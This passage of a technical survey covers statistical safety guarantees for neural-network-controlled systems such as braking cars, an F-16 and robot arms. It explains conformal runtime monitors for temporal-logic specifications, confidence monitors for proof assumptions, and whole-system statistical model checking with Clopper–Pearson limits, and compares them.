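An engineer who cannot support any value of γ can still bound the disagreement between the network and the reference measurements. For the braking car, the network's estimates will exceed the satellite-based distance by at most 3.1 m throughout the next run, with probability at least 99 per cent. This bound does not satisfy the proof's assumption, so it does not show that the car will stop in time.

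## Predicting violations while the system runs

A safety claim made before deployment describes the average run. Even if a car is safe in 99 per cent of runs, passengers in the other 1 per cent would benefit from an early warning. A predictive monitor forecasts the rest of a run from the part recorded so far, and raises an alarm unless the forecast is safe by a sufficient margin. Conformal calibration can set that margin.

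### A formula and its robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for specifications about quantities that change over time. For the braking car, one such specification is

φ = G[0,5] (d ≥ 2),

where d is the true distance to the obstacle in metres and G means "always". The formula holds if the car stays at least 2 m from the obstacle for the first 5 s, which is long enough for it to stop.

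The robustness of a run, written ρ (rho), measures by how much the run satisfies or violates the formula. It is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. At each moment, the condition d ≥ 2 has the value d − 2. "Always" takes the smallest value over the interval, so a car that stops 5 m from the obstacle has a robustness of 3, and one that stops 1.5 m away has a robustness of −0.5.

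The operator "eventually" (F) takes the largest value over the interval, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. An engineer who also wants the car to get reasonably close could add "and F[0,5] (d ≤ 10)". Stopping at 5 m still gives 3, the smaller of 3 and 5. A network that always reports 0 m stops the car 30 m away, which gives −20. If a formula combines distances with speeds, taking the smaller value means comparing metres with metres per second, so the choice of units affects the result.

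### Calibrating the predicted robustness

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, present two monitors. Both use a learned predictor that forecasts future states from past ones, so a new specification doesn't require retraining. The direct method then works as follows:

1. Fix the time t of the check, such as 2 s into the run, when the braking car is 20 m from the obstacle.
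2. In each calibration run, forecast the rest of the run from the part up to t, and compute the robustness of this forecast.
3. Subtract the robustness that the run really had. A positive score means that the forecast was too optimistic.
4. Apply the rank formula to these scores and call the result C.
5. In a new run, raise an alarm unless the predicted robustness is greater than C.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true robustness of a new run is at least the predicted robustness minus C. Suppose C is 1.2 m. If the predictor forecasts a stop 4.5 m from the obstacle, the predicted robustness is 2.5 m and the lower bound is 1.3 m, so there is no alarm. A forecast of 3 m gives a lower bound of −0.2 m, which triggers an alarm even though the car will probably satisfy the formula.

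### Calibrating the predicted states

An alarm from the direct method does not show what caused it. The indirect method calibrates the predicted states instead. It bounds the distance between the predicted and true state at each of the H future steps, and assigns δ/H of the failure probability to each step. It then computes the worst value of each condition over all states within the bound, and combines these values by the usual rules. It raises no alarm if the result is positive.

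The formula must not contain "not", because negation reverses the sign and would turn a lower bound into an upper one. Any STL formula can be rewritten in an equivalent form without negation.

When this monitor raises an alarm, an engineer or planner can look up which condition might fail and when. For the braking car, it might be the distance condition at 4.6 s. For a robot with several requirements, the alarm might concern the speed limit rather than the collision rule, and the two call for different responses.

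The indirect method provides this explanation but needs more data and is less precise than the direct method. The braking car has 30 steps left at 2 s, so at δ = 0.01 the indirect method needs at least 2,999 calibration runs, while the direct method needs 99. The indirect method is less precise because its worst case assumes that the predicted state is wrong in the most harmful direction at every step.

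### What the case studies measured

Lindemann and colleagues tested the monitors on a simulated F-16 and a simulated car, with δ = 0.05. The F-16 had to stay above 750 m for the next 200 steps, or 2 s. They used 5,680 calibration runs. The indirect method divides δ equally among the 200 steps, which gives each step 0.00025. At that level the rank formula gives position 5,680, so the largest error in the calibration set determined the bound at each step. The direct method used the 5,397th score.

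The car had to keep to its lane through a long left turn in the CARLA simulator. One controller had learned to imitate an expert, and the other used a control barrier function, a learned condition that restricts the controller to commands that keep the car safe. The first specification limited the car's distance from the lane centre. The second required the car to return close to the centre within 5 s of any larger deviation and stay there for 5 s. With only 200 calibration runs per controller, the indirect method could have covered at most ten future steps, so the experiment used only the direct method.

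Each row of the table gives the direct method's results in 100 test runs. A missed violation is a run that violated the specification but triggered no alarm.

| System | Specification | Runs in which the bound held | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | Stay above 750 m | 96 | 0 |
| Car, imitation controller | Limit the deviation | 95 | 1 |
| Car, imitation controller | Return to the centre | 98 | 1 |
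| Car, barrier controller | Limit the deviation | 95 | 0 |
| Car, barrier controller | Return to the centre | 92 | 2 |

Random variation in the calibration and test samples can easily change the car's figures by two or three runs, so 92 is consistent with the target of 95. The indirect method also missed no violations on the F-16, but its lower bounds were more pessimistic. The last column does not show how useful these monitors would be, because a monitor that raised an alarm in every run would also miss no violations.

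### The monitor that allows for distribution shift

Zhao and colleagues adapted both methods to a new environment. In the direct method, they only had to replace the quantile with the larger one described earlier.

The indirect method needed a new score. If each step has a failure probability of δ/H, the total variation distance must also be less than δ/H, or the bound becomes infinite. With δ = 0.2 and 13 future steps, the limit is 0.015. Zhao and colleagues therefore use one score for the whole forecast, which raises the limit to δ, and offer two versions of it:

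- Variant I divides the prediction error at each step by a typical error for that step and takes the largest result. It then finds the worst case over the possible states, as before.
- Variant II compares the predicted and true values of each condition in the formula. An error that doesn't affect any condition then has no effect on the bound. If the condition is the distance to a person, for example, an error that leaves this distance unchanged does not count.

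The monitors' test used the simulated robot arm, with its starting square moved by 1 cm. The arm had to place a box near a target, show it to a human inspector on the way, and move the box slowly whenever it was near the inspector. The shift estimated from the scores was 0.051 for the direct method and 0.076 for the indirect variants. The test used 1,500 calibration runs and δ = 0.2.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment 50 times with 200 test runs each. Both indirect variants exceeded the 80 per cent target. Their lower bounds on robustness were higher than those of the original indirect method, but still more conservative than those of the direct method. In the F-16 example with added noise, the indirect variants reached 80 per cent without any correction for the shift, because their bounds were already conservative.

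The arm study included only runs in which the arm finished placing the box. An operator can't know during a run whether the arm will finish, and so can't tell whether the guarantee applies to that run.

Several later papers extend these monitors. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) covers specifications about space as well as time. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) combines robustness with adaptive conformal prediction, described earlier. *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) is about an earlier step, learning a formula from runs that people have labelled as desired or undesired.

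### What the absence of an alarm does not prove

Lindemann and colleagues state their theorem in the form "the run satisfies φ with probability at least 1 − δ if the predicted robustness exceeds C". This is easy to read as a probability for the run in progress, given what the monitor has observed. But they specify that their probabilities are unconditional, and the proof supports only a statement about all runs:

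P(no alarm and a violation) ≤ δ.

Suppose the sun is low in 4 per cent of runs, and in all of these the predictor forecasts a normal stop but the car stops too late. The forecasts are accurate in the other 96 per cent. The guarantee holds at δ = 0.05, yet the monitor misses every violation, even though each one could be predicted from the low sun in the first image.

An operator needs to know how likely a cleared run is to contain a violation and how likely the monitor is to miss a violation, but δ limits these probabilities only indirectly. If the monitor clears a share p of runs, up to δ/p of the cleared runs can contain a violation, by the same argument as for certificates issued only after a pass. If a share v of all runs contains a violation, the monitor can miss up to δ/v of them. When violations are rarer than δ, it can miss them all. To guarantee that a monitor misses at most a tenth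 of violations that occur in 1 per cent of runs, an engineer needs δ = 0.001.

Calibrating only on runs that contain a violation would directly control the share of violations missed. The engineer would set the alarm threshold high enough to catch nearly all of them. This requires examples of violations, which a good system rarely produces.

A monitor can meet its guarantee over all moments and still miss a large share of violations. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, tested camera-style monitors on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset with δ = 0.1. One specification held at 96 per cent of moments. A monitor wrongly certified about 1.3 per cent of all moments as safe, well within its guarantee, but these made up 31.9 per cent of the moments at which the specification failed.

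An alarm also has to trigger a response. Suppose the car brakes fully at the first alarm. Until then, the run is the same as it would have been without the monitor, so the limit on violations that occur without an alarm still applies. After the alarm, the calibration runs no longer represent how the car behaves, and its safety depends on a separate argument about the emergency braking. For example, the car can stop in time if the alarm comes 12 m from the obstacle, but not if it comes at 9 m.

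### Many checks in one run

The guarantee so far covers a check at one fixed time, but a real monitor would check repeatedly. If the formula concerns the whole run, the probability that a run violates it without raising any alarm is still at most δ, because the bound would have to fail at every check. But the only alarm might come at the last check, when the car can no longer stop.

An operator who acts on each result as it arrives needs all of them to be right. With 30 checks at δ = 0.01, the union bound allows up to 30 per cent of runs to contain at least one wrong result. The remedy is again to use a single score for the whole run, in this case the largest amount by which any check was too optimistic.

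Hoxha and colleagues measured what this costs. Their monitors check formulas about the recent past, such as "the robot has had enough space in front of it for the last K steps". No forecast is necessary, but the monitor has to estimate the past from images, whereas the two earlier methods assume that it knows the past states. They compared two designs:

- The rolling monitor estimates seven quantities at each step and stores them. It then evaluates the formula on the stored estimates, so its bound must cover the worst error over the whole window.
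- The semantic monitor directly estimates the robustness of 70 simple formulas, which combine the seven quantities with five windows and either "always" or "eventually". One calibrated bound can cover every formula that joins these with "and" or "or", because taking a minimum or maximum never increases the largest error.

In the first test, a robot crossed a simulated junction with three pedestrians. The table gives the calibrated margin at δ = 0.1 and the share of moments that the monitor certified as safe. The specification held at practically every moment, so nearly all the moments that the monitor did not certify were false alarms.

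| Monitor | Window K | Margin, one random check | Certified | Margin, all checks in a run | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling | 1 | 0.21 | 98.6% | 6.67 | 53.0% |
| Rolling | 16 | 2.25 | 60.0% | 6.67 | 36.2% |
| Semantic | 1 | 0.33 | 98.9% | 5.78 | 54.2% |
| Semantic | 16 | 0.56 | 87.4% | 5.61 | 36.5% |

When the guarantee covers a single random check, the semantic monitor's margin hardly changes as the window lengthens, while the rolling monitor's grows tenfold. When the guarantee covers every check in a run, most of this difference disappears and all the margins become much larger, because one badly misjudged moment gives the whole run a high score. On the Waymo data, the monitors made no false certifications under this stronger guarantee. However, for the specification that held 96 per cent of the time, the semantic monitor certified only 52 per cent of moments, down from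 85 per cent under the single-check guarantee.

### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

A monitor can also check whether an existing proof applies to the current run. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, do this in three steps:

1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions. They divide the initial states and model parameters into small boxes, run the verifier on each, and take the boxes that pass as the assumption.
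2. Build a monitor for each assumption that outputs a confidence, meaning an estimate of the probability that the assumption holds given the observations so far.
3. Combine the confidences into one for the whole proof.

For the braking car, one monitor might estimate the probability that the road is dry, and another the probability that the camera is working within its limits. If the monitors output 0.95 and 0.90 and the proof depends on both assumptions, the simplest way to combine the probabilities is to multiply them, which gives 0.855.

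"Calibrated" has a different meaning here. A monitor is calibrated if, among the moments when its confidence is 0.7, the assumption holds 70 per cent of the time. Ruchkin and colleagues bring each monitor closer to this by fitting a curve to recorded data, which does not provide a conformal guarantee.

The proof ensures that safety is at least as probable as the assumptions, so if the combined confidence exceeds the probability of the assumptions by at most e, it also exceeds the probability of safety by at most e. But e can be large. Even for two perfectly calibrated monitors, the paper's bound allows the product of their confidences to be up to 25 percentage points too high. When the product is 0.9, the bound guarantees a probability of only 0.81.

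The bound also requires the assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known. Ruchkin and colleagues' proofs need both assumptions to hold, so the product is safe when violations share a cause and too high when they tend to occur at different times, as with the earlier product rule for error bounds. The paper states the reverse, that the independence requirement is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violations.

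The method's two test cases were Mountain Car and a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The car had to reach the hilltop within 110 steps, but the hill was sometimes steeper than the proof assumed. The vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 m from the pipeline for the next 30 s, and in a third of runs one of its fins could get stuck. In both cases, one monitor checked whether the state was in the verified region, and another checked whether recent observations fitted the model.

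The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. The ranking score is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen safe moment higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the observed frequency of safety.

| Monitor | Car: ranking | Car: calibration error | Vehicle: ranking | Vehicle: calibration error |
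|---|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.699 | 0.285 | 0.796 | 0.111 |
| Model only | 0.674 | 0.241 | 0.659 | 0.239 |
| Product | 0.784 | 0.129 | 0.821 | 0.107 |
| Weighted average | 0.742 | 0.223 | 0.807 | 0.188 |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.129 | 0.829 | 0.079 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.760 | 0.328 | 0.917 | 0.140 |

Every combination ranked moments better than either monitor alone. Logistic regression and the Bayesian estimate need recordings of both monitors on the same runs, whereas separate teams can develop the monitors if their outputs are only multiplied together. The results for the vehicle are less certain than those for the car because they come from only 194 runs, compared with 2,002.

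When the assumptions were violated, both systems usually failed. The car reached the hilltop in time in 18 per cent of these cases, and the vehicle stayed within its limits in 6 per cent.

High confidence was less reliable. Ruchkin and colleagues grouped the product's outputs into ten confidence bands and found that, in both studies, the product overestimated safety by about 18 percentage points in the worst band. They then refitted the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. For the vehicle, the product then underestimated safety in every band, but its average calibration error rose from 0.107 to 0.310. For the car, the worst overestimate hardly changed, because one of the monitors became more overconfident when its confidence was above 90 per cent. They suggest using such monitors as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

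## Testing the whole system instead

All the claims so far derive a probability of safety from a component's error. An engineer who has complete runs of the finished system can instead count how many were unsafe, which is the basis of statistical model checking. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) describes using the method to test whether a system meets its specification with at least a chosen probability, and to estimate the probability that it does. The runs can come from a simulator or a real machine, but they must be independent draws from the conditions in which the system will operate.

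### The Clopper–Pearson limit

Suppose k of N runs are unsafe. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit at confidence 1 − β is the risk p at which k or fewer unsafe runs would have probability exactly β:

Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k.

This is the same binomial sum that described the risk left after calibration. The limit falls below the true risk only when the sample contains unusually few unsafe runs, which happens with probability at most β. With no unsafe runs, the formula reduces to p = 1 − β^(1/N). The table gives the limits for 999 runs at 95 per cent confidence.

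| Unsafe runs in 999 | Upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.63% |
| 4 | 0.91% |
| 9 | 1.57% |

Formulas other than Clopper–Pearson either need more data or do not guarantee the stated confidence. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) compares the number of runs needed to estimate a probability to within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence. Clopper–Pearson needs at most 9,701, while the Okamoto bound, a form of Hoeffding's inequality, needs 18,445. The difference is larger when failures are rare. For 999 runs without a collision, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 3.9 per cent on the collision probability, compared with 0.30 per cent from Clopper–Pearson.

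The textbook Wald interval, which approximates the binomial distribution with a normal one, has the opposite fault. If no run fails, it has zero width and puts the risk at zero. *MCPA* (2019) tested it with samples of 10⁸ trials and a true failure probability of 10⁻⁸. The nominal 95 per cent interval contained the true value less than 80 per cent of the time, whereas the Clopper–Pearson interval had at least 95 per cent coverage for every probability.

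### Stopping early

The Clopper–Pearson guarantee assumes that the engineer fixes the number of runs, N, in advance. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is at most 1 per cent, the engineer needs 299 runs with no collision, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two. If the true risk is just over 1 per cent, each of these tests has about a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing the system. But an engineer who checks after 299 runs, continues to 473 if the system has not passed, and then to 628 if it still has not, has a 9.3 per cent chance of wrongly passing it. Further checks would raise this figure.

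Budde and colleagues found a similar fault in many tools, which check the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. This can push coverage below the stated level. Of ten tools that let users choose a precision instead of a number of runs, only two used a provably sound method by default.

The sequential probability ratio test is a sound alternative. The engineer chooses an acceptable risk and an unacceptable one, such as 0.1 and 1 per cent. After each run, the engineer divides the probability of the results so far at a 1 per cent risk by their probability at a 0.1 per cent risk. A collision multiplies this ratio by 10, and a safe run multiplies it by about 0.991. The engineer rejects the system if the ratio reaches 20 and accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/20. The probabilities of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting a system are then each at most 5 per cent. If there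 are no collisions, the engineer accepts the system after 332 runs, and each collision adds about 254 runs. The guarantee does not cover systems with a risk between the two values, which may be accepted or rejected.

### Counting collisions in the calibration runs

Calibrating an error bound for whole runs already requires complete runs with the true states recorded, and those records also show which runs ended in a collision. If none of the 999 braking runs did, the collision risk is at most 0.30 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, while the composite claim from the same runs allowed 1 per cent. In that case, counting collisions gives a tighter bound with less work, and it is unclear what the proof adds.

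The comparison is slightly unfair because the 1 per cent figure is marginal and came from fixing δ in advance. Two of the 999 runs exceeded the 4 m tolerance, which gives a composite limit of 0.63 per cent at the same 95 per cent confidence.

Counting collisions still gives a smaller Clopper–Pearson limit than counting runs that break the error bound, and it can never give a larger one on the same runs. If the proof is correct, every run with a collision breaks the bound, so the number of runs with a collision can't exceed the number that break the bound. For a fixed number of runs, a smaller count always gives a smaller limit. The two limits are equal only if every run that breaks the bound also has a collision, or if no run breaks it.

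Counting collisions also requires fewer assumptions. If worn brakes decelerate the car at only 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop and tolerates an overestimate of only 1.5 m, so the proof for 4 m no longer applies. Tests of the complete car include the effect of its real brakes. They also need less ground truth, because the engineer only has to know whether the car hit something. In the earlier example, annotators and the network both overlooked white lorries, and the car crashed in 2 per cent of runs. About 20 of 999 test runs would end in a collision, which the engineer would easily notice.

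But on a real road, a safety driver would intervene before most of those collisions. The engineer can count every intervention as a failure, which is cautious, or calculate whether the car would have stopped on its own, which again requires a model of its dynamics.

### Studies of whole runs

In *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020) tested complete simulated runs of three systems with neural-network controllers: Mountain Car, a walking robot and a magnet held in the air by an electromagnet. The robot's controller had two layers of 400 neurons, which made it too large for Verisig and similar tools to verify. The statistical checks each needed between 2 and 330 runs on average, and the slowest took less than a minute.

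The numbers of runs are small because the checks were for success rates between 30 and 98 per cent, and many of the true rates were far from the rate being tested. Two failures in two runs are strong evidence against a success rate of 90 per cent, because a system with that rate would fail both runs only 1 per cent of the time. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system is safe at least 90 per cent of the time takes 29 successes in a row, and showing that it is safe at least 99 per cent of the time takes 299.

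Zarei and colleagues also keep adding runs until the Clopper–Pearson calculation reaches the desired significance, which has the same problem as the repeated checks above. They repeated each experiment 100 times. In one check on the magnet, with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent, 8 of the 100 repetitions disagreed with the majority. With so few repetitions, the excess could be due to chance, but the stopping rule could also have contributed.

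Conformal prediction can also be applied to whole runs. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) train a network to steer a simulated car between obstacles to a target. For each step, they first compute a backward reachable set, which contains states from which some command provably keeps the car safe and takes it into the next set. The network learns to aim for the centre of the next set. The proof shows that a suitable command exists, but not that the network will choose it. They consider reachability tools impractical for checking the network's choices over so many steps, so they test complete runs instead.

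For each step, the paper defines an obstacle-free box around the planned path. A run's score is the total distance by which it leaves the boxes or misses the target, so a score of zero means the run was safe. In each of three scenarios, all 1,000 test runs scored zero. At δ = 0.001, the rank formula selects the 1,000th score, which is zero, so the paper concludes that a new run is safe with 99.9 per cent confidence.

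Here the conformal method amounts to counting failures, because the bound is zero only if no run failed. The 99.9 per cent is a marginal probability, which means it is averaged over the sets of test runs that could have been drawn. From the same data, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99.7 per cent of runs are safe. A controller that failed in 0.2 per cent of runs, twice the claimed rate, would have a 13.5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure.

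Xu and colleagues also tested the controller under conditions outside the formal guarantee. It had no failures when they enlarged the set of starting states by up to 30 per cent. Each simulated run took less than 0.03 seconds, so a million runs would take about 8 hours.

### Reusing a bound with a new controller

One argument for the composite claim is that engineers often change their systems. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) objects that purely statistical certification requires complete recertification after even a slight modification. Vin and colleagues argue that splitting a system into components lets engineers retest only the ones that changed.

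Sharing one perception bound across several proofs can require far less data than testing each whole system. Suppose a company wants to certify ten versions of a controller at a risk of 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence that all ten claims are true. If it tests each version separately and divides β equally, each gets 0.005 and needs 528 complete runs without a failure, or 5,280 in total. If a perception bound holds for every controller, 299 calibration items are enough to support all ten proofs, because they rely on the same calibration sample and β does not need to be divided.

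But a bound calibrated on runs under the old controller is valid only for that controller, so the engineer has to collect new runs anyway. The engineer could then count collisions in those runs, and the old bound would not reduce the testing needed.

The argument therefore works only for bounds that don't depend on the controller. One example is Dixit and colleagues' bound on the worst error from every position in a room, but this bound is wider. Another is error probabilities for sufficiently detailed states, but these require data for every state.

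### Cheaper data from component tests

Component tests can also provide more data for the same money. If recording a human-driven approach to an obstacle costs a twentieth as much as a complete test of the automatic system, the budget for 999 complete runs pays for 19,980 recordings. If none of the recordings contains an overestimate above 4 m, the composite limit is 0.015 per cent, compared with 0.30 per cent from 999 complete runs without a collision. But if overestimates exceed 4 m in 0.2 per cent of recordings, the composite limit can't fall below 0.2 per cent, however many recordings the engineer collects.

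This argument also fails when errors depend on the controller, because a human driver approaches obstacles differently from the automatic system. Driving the recorded approaches at the same speeds and distances as the automatic system would help, but the engineer would have to show that the match is close enough.

In a simulator, complete runs may provide evidence faster than verification does. Verifying the best version of the racing car took 212.5 hours. If a simulated run takes 8 seconds, about 95,600 runs would fit in the same time, and if none of them failed, the upper limit on the probability of failure would be about 0.003 per cent. That limit would apply only to the simulator, whereas the composite claim could use errors recorded on the real car.

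### Seeing where the risk lies

A count of collisions doesn't show whether the safe runs were nearly unsafe, or which component caused a failure. A composite claim gives the engineer an error tolerance for each component and shows how close the component's errors come to that tolerance.

Whole runs also provide much of this information. The engineer can score each braking run by the car's final distance from the obstacle. If the tenth smallest of 999 distances is 1.8 m, the next run will end at least 1.8 m away with probability at least 0.99, whatever the dynamics. Xu and colleagues' score is less informative because it is zero for every safe run. Measuring how far each run stayed from the edges of the boxes would have shown the remaining margin.

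Whole-run methods can also identify dangerous conditions. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) combines conformal calibration with a surrogate model, an approximation of the full system that takes less computation to run. *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Qin, Xia and colleagues) refines this method to give separate guarantees for parts of the parameter space, so a designer can restrict the system to the parts where the guarantee is adequate.

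The composite claim's only remaining distinction is that it explains failures. A collision may result from a bad estimate, weak brakes or a mistake in the controller, and the number of collisions alone does not distinguish them. The explanation helps an engineer improve the system, but it doesn't reduce the stated risk. It also works when errors depend on the controller, because it concerns a single fixed system.

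### States that tests rarely reach

A proof covers rare starting states as thoroughly as common ones. Suppose one run in 10,000 starts at 12 m/s instead of 10. The car then needs 14.4 m to stop but may start braking only 13.8 m from the obstacle, so it can crash even with perfect estimates. A sample of 999 runs has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such start. An attempt to prove safety for speeds up to 12 m/s would fail and reveal the problem.

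Sampling is a poor way to search for such states. Liu and colleagues used simulated robot arms to measure how quickly the largest gap in a sampled reachable set shrinks with more runs. Their fitted curves imply that halving the gap takes about 12 times as many runs for an arm with four state dimensions and about 65 times as many for one with eight. Searching deliberately for informative starting states reduces these figures to about 7 and 23.

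The proof finds rare failures of the controller and dynamics, but not rare failures of perception. As with the white lorries, a network could be badly wrong in every run that starts at 12 m/s without noticeably affecting the calibrated bound. This limit applies whether or not the errors depend on the controller, but it is more serious if the controller often steers into rare states.

### Comparing and combining the two

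*Bridging Dimensions* compared conformal prediction with and without a proof. Adding the proof certified more safe starting cells, but did so consistently only when the bound covered the distance between runs. This is compatible with the counting argument above, which concerns one risk averaged over all starting states. The study instead tested which of many small cells were safe, and a proof can distinguish neighbouring cells without separate data for each. However, the calibrated bound was still an average over each region.

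In the CARLA braking study described earlier, 500 complete runs gave a much narrower range for the overall collision probability than the perception model did with large distance bins.

Engineers can also combine testing with the proof, using the proof to choose which runs need a full test, much as in ScenicProver. Suppose recordings are easy to collect and an engineer can reproduce any recorded approach in a complete test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk of collision is at most 1 in 10,000, the engineer needs 29,956 approaches without a collision. If overestimates exceed 4 m in 2 of every 999 approaches, the proof covers all but about 60, and only those need complete tests. This reduction in testing depends on the proof being correct and on the recordings containing the errors that the controller would encounter.

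| Available evidence | Stronger claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Complete runs of the final system | Whole-system count | Every unsafe run also breaks the error bound, but not the reverse |
| Complete runs, none of which breaks the bound | Equal limits | Both counts are zero, but the whole-system count needs no model |
| Complete runs, with uncertain dynamics | Whole-system count | The proof may not describe the real machine |
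| Old calibration data and a new controller, with a bound valid for any controller | Composite | The bound still applies, but old whole-system tests do not |
| Old calibration data and a new controller, with a bound that depends on the controller | Neither until there are new runs, then the whole-system count | Both kinds of old evidence describe the old system |
| Many cheap recordings and few complete runs, with errors that do not depend on the controller | Composite, if errors rarely exceed the tolerance | The larger sample gives a lower limit |
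| Cheap recordings that engineers can reproduce as complete tests | Both together | The proof covers most cases, and tests cover the rest |
| Few runs from each of many starting regions | Composite, if the error bound holds in each region | The proof distinguishes regions without separate tests |
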